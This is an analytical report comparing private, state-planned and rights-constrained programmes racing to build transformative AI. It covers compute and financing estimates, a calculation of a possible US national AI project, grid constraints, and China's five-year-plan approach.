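# Who Builds Transformative AI First: Scenarios for Private, State-Planned and Rights-Constrained Programmes

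## The question, the three kinds of programme and the inputs they need

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The frontier companies, which train models at or near the best capability of the day, are mostly American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Chinese firms compete with them under a national plan. The European Union regulates the technology under laws that put individual rights first. Some writers expect, or want, the US government or an alliance of states to take over development. Whoever builds transformative AI first could gain a large economic and military lead.

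Writers have published conflicting answers to the question of who will build transformative AI first. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many advanced chips China can obtain. Some is only apparent, because the writers mean different things by "first" and make different kinds of claim.

### What "first" means, and what kind of claim it is

A developer is first to train if it finishes the computation that produces a transformative AI model before anyone else. It is first to deploy if it puts such a model to use before anyone else, whether for customers or for its own staff. Whoever can decide what the model does and who may use it controls the model, even if another organisation trained it.

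Suppose a Californian company finishes training a model in March and keeps it for its own researchers. In July the US government takes control of who can use it. In August a Chinese company releases a somewhat weaker model that is still good enough to transform whole industries. The Californian company was first to train such a model, the Chinese company was first to release one to the public, and the US government controls access to the stronger model.

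The delay between training a model and releasing it publicly may grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, projects that leading companies will shift computing power away from outside customers and towards internal deployment, especially to automate their own research. Outsiders could then learn of a transformative model well after it had begun to have major effects. Control can also change hands without a change of builder. *Digital Disintegration*, an academic article on digital sovereignty, describes states that assert authority over key AI inputs, often through selective alliances with the firms that own them.

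The published cases also differ in kind. A scenario is a possible course of events, a forecast attaches a probability to an event, and a proposal says what ought to happen. A scenario of five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has only about a one-in-three chance of coming true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It can still be useful if it exposes a step that planners overlooked. A forecast needs an outcome definite enough to check later. A proposal may be sound even if nobody expects governments to adopt it, and a forecaster may think a government takeover likely and still dread it. Many works mix these kinds. AI 2027 sets out a scenario with dates, and its supplements add numerical estimates that can be checked against events.

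### Bradford's three regimes

The three kinds of programme come from work on regulation by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay from the 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford sorted the leading digital powers by the aims of their rules. The US regime is market-driven. It protects free speech, the free internet and incentives to innovate, and gives government a limited role. China's regime is state-driven and seeks technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens say to one another. The EU's regime is rights-driven. Its regulators intervene to protect fundamental rights and a fair marketplace, and weigh free speech against other rights such as dignity and privacy.

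Carried over to AI development, this gives three kinds of programme:

- A privately run programme, in which a company decides what to train and release, mainly with investors' and customers' money.
- A state-planned programme, in which a government sets the goals and steers money, chips and firms towards them, whoever owns the firms.
- A rights-constrained programme, in which laws protecting individuals limit what developers may train and deploy.

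Applying Bradford's categories to AI programmes has a drawback, because they classify ways of regulating rather than the ability to build. She expected the world's more important choice to be between the European and Chinese regimes, with the American one in decline. That is an arguable prediction about whose rules other countries will copy, but it would be a strange one about who trains the strongest model, since the EU has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the US has two-thirds, according to estimates in CaixaBank Research's *Differentiated strategies for governing AI*.

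The typology has critics even as a description of regulation. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, accepted that China's approach is distinctive but thought the contrast between the US and Europe exaggerated. Federal research money underwrote Silicon Valley for decades, and tax credits and government purchases helped Apple grow. A state that subsidises its firms is intervening in the market, even if it regulates them lightly. Bradford concedes such exceptions and claims only to identify a central tendency. Huq observes that this concession makes the typology more plausible but harder to test.

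Wenlong Li (2026) objects that the three labels hide the variety within each regime. According to Xiaotong Sun's summary in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Li argues that the labels miss the conflicts between domestic interests, the gap between a law's text and its enforcement, and the way regulation and industry shape each other. In the US, for example, President Trump ordered federal officials in December 2025 to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws. California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and independent safety audits that share definitions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that together these laws pull American rules towards something comparable to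 the EU's AI Act. Sun concludes that Bradford's broad lines still hold and that Li is right about the movement within them.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, goes further. It calls Bradford's book dated and replaces the single label with two measures, how much control the state exerts over AI and how concentrated private power is. It counts state control only where a government has both the will and the means to exert it. By these measures, China combines strong state control with firms that serve state objectives, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 brings US federal policy closer to that position. Amazon and Microsoft supported or advised the project, which is relevant to its recommendation of only moderate state control for Europe. The distinction matters for who builds first because a company can keep its owners, staff and investors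 and still come under heavy state direction, so a programme that starts as privately run may not stay that way.

### Training compute and the other inputs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Researchers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, or in numbers of chips. The amount that goes into training a model follows from four quantities:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time*

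Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. Chips lose the rest of the time waiting for memory and for one another. The page uses the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent and 86,400 seconds in a day, the training run used an estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

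The same calculation works for much larger projects. A hundred thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is about 17 times the total for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts at around 2 × 10²⁵. A rival with half as many chips could reach the same total by training for twice as long. Chip counts alone therefore do not determine which models a developer can train, and outsiders often have to guess the other figures in the calculation. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of an estimate it labels "speculative", meaning that it could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 31.

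Better algorithms and data multiply what each unit of compute achieves. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives the usual way of writing this:

*effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute*

If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is a factor of three, and a developer can train as if it had three times as many chips.

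Nobody knows how fast this multiplier grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates roughly 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the models that reach a given capability with the least compute, which is close to what a follower cares about, but it averages the results using subjective weights. Epoch AI warns that such trend lines are often based on only a few models.

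The spread greatly affects who will be first and for how long. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, a follower two years behind needs a ninth of the compute the leader used, but if it falls by a factor of 60, the follower needs only 1/3,600. At the faster rate, the head start protects the leader only if it does something decisive in those two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme of the fast case, in which a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments could no longer restrain AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

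*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds for frontier models, a follower with few chips gains less from the same idea than the leader did. That is a big assumption, because the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also leave out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress. A follower can get some of that benefit by training on the output of a stronger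 model.

A bigger training run also doesn't always produce a better model. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI using a smaller model and putting more into post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from the bulk of its data.

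The formula depends on four other inputs: money, energy, talent and chip supply. Developers need money for chips, buildings and staff long before a model earns anything. Energy limits how many chips a site can run. By Epoch AI's method, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling, so a hundred thousand of them need roughly 140 megawatts. Skilled staff find better algorithms, prepare the data and keep thousands of chips working together. Chip supply limits how many chips a developer can buy, whatever its budget. Epoch AI locates the tightest limits in advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and in the high-bandwidth memory itself.

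### State support and pressure

A government can change most of these quantities without training anything itself. It can fund developers directly through grants, subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans. CaixaBank Research finds that China's central and provincial authorities use all of these, while in the US civilian and defence research agencies have funded early work. The state can also be a customer, mostly through defence and security agencies in the US, and in China through large state-owned enterprises as well. Help with power and permits can matter as much as money. Epoch AI reckons that a developer who wants new power stations must plan three to five years ahead, and a government that approves sites and grid connections quickly can shorten the wait. Its security services can also vet staff and protect data centres, since a rival who steals a finished model gets the result of the training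 without paying for it.

Export controls target rivals by barring companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. Huq explains that the American rules extend to foreign companies whose products depend even indirectly on US intellectual property. Chipmakers also lose customers because of the controls.

Other measures give the state some control over the builder. With equity, a government owns shares in a company and has a claim on its profits, sometimes with a vote. A government can go further and use compulsion. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president compel companies to prioritise or accept government orders, and its section 705 lets the president demand information from industry. In 2021 the Commerce Department implicitly threatened to use its authority under the Act against TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most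 of the world's advanced chips. Because TSMC depended on American suppliers, patents and buyers, the threat was enough to make it hand over information about its customers, including some in China. Huq cautions that firms with enough market power and a global presence may be able to resist such pressure. When a government's control over AI companies grows through many such measures without it ever taking ownership, the process is called soft nationalisation.

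### Five questions for every case

Labels such as "private" and "state-planned" leave open who decides what at the moments that matter. Five questions bring that out.

1. **Who starts and stops training?** It may be a chief executive, a board, a ministry or a president. In a government-led project the government decides this and also acquires the finished model.
2. **Who holds the model?** Possession means having the file of trained parameters and the chips to run it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, nobody holds it alone.
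3. **Who can veto its use?** A company may refuse a military customer, and a regulator may keep a model off the market. A veto is worth little if the holder can ignore it.
4. **Which rules bind the builder?** The EU has applied duties to general-purpose models since August 2025. The US has state laws but no comprehensive federal one, and China makes certain services file their algorithms with the authorities. Li's point about enforcement applies to all of them.
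5. **What does the author assume about rivals?** They may be close behind or far behind, willing to steal or willing to bargain. A writer who puts China two months behind the US will give different advice from one who puts it two years behind, even if they agree about everything else.

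## Private companies, and what a national project could buy

As of late 2026, executives at a few American companies decide when frontier training runs start and stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest models. Meta is spending heavily to catch up. SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, trains its own models and rents chips to competitors.

The order among the leaders can change quickly. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) placed DeepMind behind Anthropic and OpenAI at autonomous coding tasks, but still in contention. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion by the end of March, and reportedly to near $45 billion by May. A company growing that fast can soon afford far more chips, so its position in 2025 is a poor predictor of its position in 2027.

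### How much compute the companies use

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and running finished models.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
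|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI (now part of SpaceX) |

OpenAI has disclosed more than the others. It reported that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates which chips that power could run and checks the result against the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which gives a similar total of 1.64 million.

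Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip by using chips designed by Amazon and Google. Outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and their other businesses, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or less than Anthropic.

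Companies use most of this capacity to run experiments and serve users, rather than to train the next big model. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI had earlier found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and a smaller part for final training runs.

### The compute that frontier companies do not use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long buyers take to get new chips running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The three companies' 3.5 million in the table is 22 per cent of the larger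 total and 30 per cent of the smaller.

Epoch AI also concluded that the five developers in the table probably had less than half of the world's compute. This is less certain, because the September estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the larger total but 51 per cent of the smaller.

Much of the rest is used to select posts and advertisements. The systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed are large neural networks of the same basic design as language models, and outside analysts thought they used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Some compute also goes to smaller developers training models, the many firms running open-weight models, and work in image and video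 generation, biology and robotics. Epoch AI did not attempt a full breakdown.

The frontier companies can therefore grow for a while by taking a larger share of the existing supply. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the total and kept growing a third faster than it, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world produces chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

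### Who owns the chips and who pays

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only major company devoted solely to AI that owned most of its compute.

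Some companies that rent computing power to AI developers also compete with them. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. The xAI deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Although a developer in this position controls its own model, it depends on competitors for the compute to train the next one.

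Customers pay for part of the build-out. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, less than its bill for compute alone, so investors covered the difference. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before.

The companies that build the data centres spend far more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 from company earnings reports and calls: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, the four plan to spend as much as $740 billion, and SpaceX's planned $88 billion brings the total to $828 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the range for the first four at $720–740 billion and reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per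 cent more than a year earlier. The totals cover buildings and other equipment as well as AI chips.

### Epoch AI's calculation of a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated how much compute such a programme could obtain, without recommending or predicting one. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI resources, and spend as large a share of the economy as the country spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings.

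At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA received 0.8 per cent at the peak of the Apollo programme, which would be about $244 billion. The calculation uses the Apollo figure.

1. **Money for hardware.** The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. Eighty per cent buys hardware and the rest covers other costs.
2. **Speed per dollar.** In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, the H100's value for money. This improves by 30 per cent a year, so three equal budgets buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much as the first alone.
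3. **Peak speed.** The product is 0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
4. **Useful speed.** Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, but the chips achieve only 40 per cent of their peak. Together these leave about 1.4 × 10²² operations per second.
5. **Training time.** A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho describe this result as about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which they put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio is about 5,700, and the 10,000 figure fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the Manhattan Project's rate, the budget would be half as large, and the run would use about 2,800 times GPT-4's compute.

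The hardware in step 3 equals about 17 million H100s. That is ten times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and, if installation takes three months, slightly more than all the AI compute operating in the world at that time.

Berg and Ho reached a similar answer by a second method. They projected Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and assumed that the US would keep its present share of the world's compute and that the project would take over nearly all US compute. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and, by their account, around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With 8-bit training and 40 per cent utilisation, as in the first method, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline estimate.

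Either way, the run would come about two years ahead of the existing trend. Berg and Ho, writing in July 2025, expected it by the end of 2027, but that timetable has slipped. A project that began buying in 2027 and spread its purchases over three years would be ready around the end of 2029, although the same money would buy more by then.

### Limits on power and chips

Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. They assumed that a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, that cooling and similar overheads add 10 per cent, that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and that utilisation is 40 per cent.

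This looks too low. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts. Even if the whole stock gained two more years of efficiency improvements, it would need about 15 gigawatts. The likely cause is the utilisation figure. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced the power draw in proportion to it, but a chip waiting for data still uses much of its full power.

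Berg and Ho did not expect electricity to constrain the project more than chips would. New power stations take years to build, but American utilities and developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give those orders priority and concentrate the plants near one site, at a cost of about $8 billion. It could also enlarge projects under way at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from nearby power stations. If the project needs 15 gigawatts, the planned gas plants would supply little more than half of it, and the government would have to requisition much more existing power for a single site than Berg and Ho had in mind.

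A war over Taiwan is one of the likelier reasons for launching a national project, but it would cut off access to the factories that make the chips. The calculation also leaves out the rise in chip prices that such a large, sudden government order would cause. More money would not easily speed up some of the work. Before a very large training run, engineers train a series of smaller models to find out what fails as the scale grows. Berg and Ho suggest that such difficulties partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected, and a national project would attempt a much bigger increase in scale.

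### What a state could still add

An Apollo-scale national project would spend $732 billion over three years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about that much in 2026 alone. Amazon's share, $220 billion, is nearly as much as the project would spend in an average year.

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' position, because their spending is split among competing firms, many countries and uses unrelated to frontier AI. OpenAI's $50 billion for compute is about a fifth of the project's annual budget. But OpenAI is growing quickly and expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, it would have 11 million H100-equivalents even with no improvement in chips since 2025. The Apollo budget buys 17 million. Money alone no longer gives the state much of an advantage while investors remain willing to fund the companies.

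Pooling is a clearer advantage, because a government could put rival developers' chips to work on a single training run. If the five developers in the table had combined their compute at the end of 2025, they would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would take about eleven months to reach that total alone. Berg and Ho similarly estimated that consolidation without extra money would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. To gain more, the government would have to take chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and other ordinary businesses. Five companies own most of the hardware, so it would have few owners to negotiate with, but taking the chips would interrupt the services whose revenue pays for the data centres.

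Government help with construction may matter more than it did when Berg and Ho wrote. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Microsoft spent less than analysts predicted in the third quarter of 2026, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The company's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. A company in that position has money it cannot yet turn into compute, so quicker permits and grid connections would help it more than a larger budget.

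A state could also impose secrecy. Listed companies tell investors every quarter what they spend, and OpenAI has published its power capacity, so outsiders can estimate how much compute each developer has. A government could classify its project's budget and results, but it could hardly hide a site that uses more electricity than New York. A secret model would also earn nothing from the public, so taxpayers would have to replace the revenue from customers. Berg and Ho did not specify how secret the project would be.

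### How durable the private money is

Private developers depend on investors who can change their minds. Of the five companies with the $828 billion plans, all except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, according to Chittum. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's grew by 48 per cent, but Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its overall results disappointed investors.

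Companies are filling the gap with debt. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a developer that spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. This can make demand look stronger than it is, and trouble at one firm quickly spreads to others.

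According to Bank of England figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the large cloud companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 per cent of all bond borrowing by investment-grade companies. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees to separate companies set up to own data centres, which makes it hard for lenders to judge what the cloud companies may eventually owe. The Bank expects AI businesses to need still more finance in 2027.

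The Bank warned of fragility but did not predict a collapse. In the final week of the worst of the autumn's market swings, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Prices then partly recovered, without serious damage elsewhere. A longer fall would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic before it hurt Google or Microsoft. The two developers rent their compute and need new funding to pay growing bills, while the cloud companies own the chips and have other profitable businesses.

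Falling investment would slow the private programme but wouldn't stop it. Epoch AI notes that the stock of compute can keep growing for years even if annual spending stays flat, because new chips add to those already installed and each generation is better. A government could buy idle data centres or rescue a failing developer, perhaps in exchange for shares, but it would also face difficult borrowing conditions. The Bank of England reported that government bond yields in several advanced economies were near their highest in two decades, and said that AI investment may itself be pushing up real interest rates.

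### Grids and chip supply

Electricity may limit the companies sooner than lenders do. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under present policies, roughly double today's amount. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* records a 50 per cent rise in electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres in 2025, against 17 per cent for data centres as a whole.

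*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported that the agency had counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Running continuously at that capacity, they would consume about 440 terawatt-hours a year. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026) reported that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than current total peak demand. These totals reflect what developers have announced, and they will not build all of it.

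Companies can avoid waiting for the grid by building gas plants beside their data centres. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that an AI data centre's demand can rise and fall too sharply within short periods for an on-site gas plant to follow, so developers are adding batteries. Companies also face shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to the IEA's November outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A national project would buy from the same factories. It could take a larger share of their output, but it could not quickly increase that output.

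### Whether decentralised training spreads the advantage

Developers can reduce the strain on any one grid by dividing a training run among several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites regularly exchange and combine their changes to the model, so the copies stay nearly the same.

The exchange takes time. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries a terabit per second would take 16 seconds, a long wait if it follows every training step. Engineers can let each site take many steps between exchanges, but the copies then diverge and some of the training may be wasted. They can also compress the changes before sending them.

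The method removes much of the difficulty of powering a national project. Berg and Ho calculated the electricity for a single site because that is the hardest case. A run needing 15 gigawatts could instead use about 28 sites of the average size in the IEA's count. The government would still have to find the electricity, but not all in one place. A large private company could do the same, which weakens the argument that only a state could obtain enough electricity.

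Decentralised training might also let organisations without a large data centre pool their chips, but they would have to agree on a model, trust one another with it, and give up other work for months. The 29 per cent of the world's compute outside the five biggest owners came to nearly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if 16 million were operating worldwide. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic used between them, but it includes the chips of Chinese companies and of smaller cloud firms whose customers are already using them.

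Suppose a coalition of universities and small firms nonetheless gathers 500,000 H100-equivalents but achieves only 30 per cent utilisation because of slow connections and mismatched equipment. A company with 1.7 million in its own linked data centres achieves 40 per cent. The company has 3.4 times as many chips but gets 4.5 times as much training compute over the same number of days. The coalition can train a model that none of its members could have trained alone, but the company can use the same technique to link more of its own sites.

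## China: a state-planned programme built on private firms

China's leading AI models come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The government plans the programme by setting national goals for these companies, subsidising data centres and deciding which foreign chips they may import. Analysts disagree about whether the plan is to build AGI.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies four interpretations to the evidence on China's approach and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. Stokes also doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to use it for valuable tasks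 at a lower cost than the alternatives. A government that shares this view has less reason to hurry towards AGI and more reason to spread the use of the AI it already has.

### Whether AGI is the goal

Five-year plans are among China's most authoritative policy documents, and they guide budgets, regulation and officials' incentives. The fifteenth, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, so the argument that Beijing's plans never mention AGI is out of date.

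The plan's wording is cautious, though. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina newsletter, 2026) reviews all 30 mentions of AI and finds that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which does not necessarily carry the same connotations. The plan calls for industry-specific models alongside general ones, so Beijing is not relying only on ever larger general models.

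Most of the plan's AI policy concerns practical use. The plan calls for China to first become self-reliant in chips, computing infrastructure, basic software and data, and then use AI to raise productivity across industry. The head of the national planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan, about $1.4 trillion, by 2030. China could reach that figure without AGI if enough businesses adopted ordinary AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models that March. But MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies.

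The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI matters more than this suggests. Beijing and several provinces have had local AGI initiatives since 2020, and the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set national targets that Jamestown links to AGI. On this view, frontier research and wide adoption support each other, with research giving the party-state control over general intelligence and adoption bringing revenue and political legitimacy.

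Chan (2026) testified to the House Select Committee on China that there are several AI races rather than one. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models, adoption and AI in physical machines. Chan attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital.

The shortage makes the documents hard to interpret, because a government that wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also emphasise efficiency and practical use. A better test is what Beijing does when faster progress at the frontier conflicts with another aim. In 2026 it had to make such a choice over imported chips.

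### How state support reaches the companies

Local governments carry out much of the programme. Beijing has used subsidies and other incentives to encourage them to build computing capacity "moderately ahead" of demand, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. Large technology companies and state-owned enterprises are leading the development of AI computing centres in more than 30 cities. A national scheme called East Data, West Compute sends some computing work to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. But many western sites still handle storage and general-purpose computing, and contribute little to training frontier models.

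The state also invests through its national chip fund, whose third phase, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to spend over many years. Leading AI developers are running heavy losses and receive help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House Select Committee on China.

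Private investment also matters. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) estimates spending by Chinese cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend roughly ten times as much in 2026, although their total includes other equipment. The Chinese state would have to spend a very large amount to close that gap, and no public evidence suggests that it has.

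*China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a "state-directed campaign" to dominate AI. The report is by Strider, an intelligence company, and SCSP, an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness in AI. Its count of more than 250 specialised AI data centres is the best-known measure of the state's effort. *New report details China’s push to dominate artificial intelligence* (Erwin, 2025) notes that the count covers sites "built or announced", so some may not exist yet.

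Even finished sites may do little AI work. CCID Consulting, a government-backed think tank, had counted more than 250 data centres built or under construction by June 2024. *China sees glut of AI data centres* (Pan, 2024) reported that local governments, state telecoms operators and private investors were building fast enough to risk a glut. Demand was weak, and mismatched chips made the problem worse. Local officials can meet construction targets by filling buildings with such chips, even though AI developers cannot easily train large models there.

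China's share of the world's AI compute is smaller than some totals suggest. Pan gives the country 26 per cent of all computing power in mid-2024, but that figure is not limited to AI chips. At the end of 2025, the five biggest American owners held 71 per cent of AI compute, and Chinese owners shared the rest with European, Middle Eastern and smaller American ones. Chinese developers can use more AI compute than Chinese owners hold, since they also rent chips abroad.

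### Directed chip purchases

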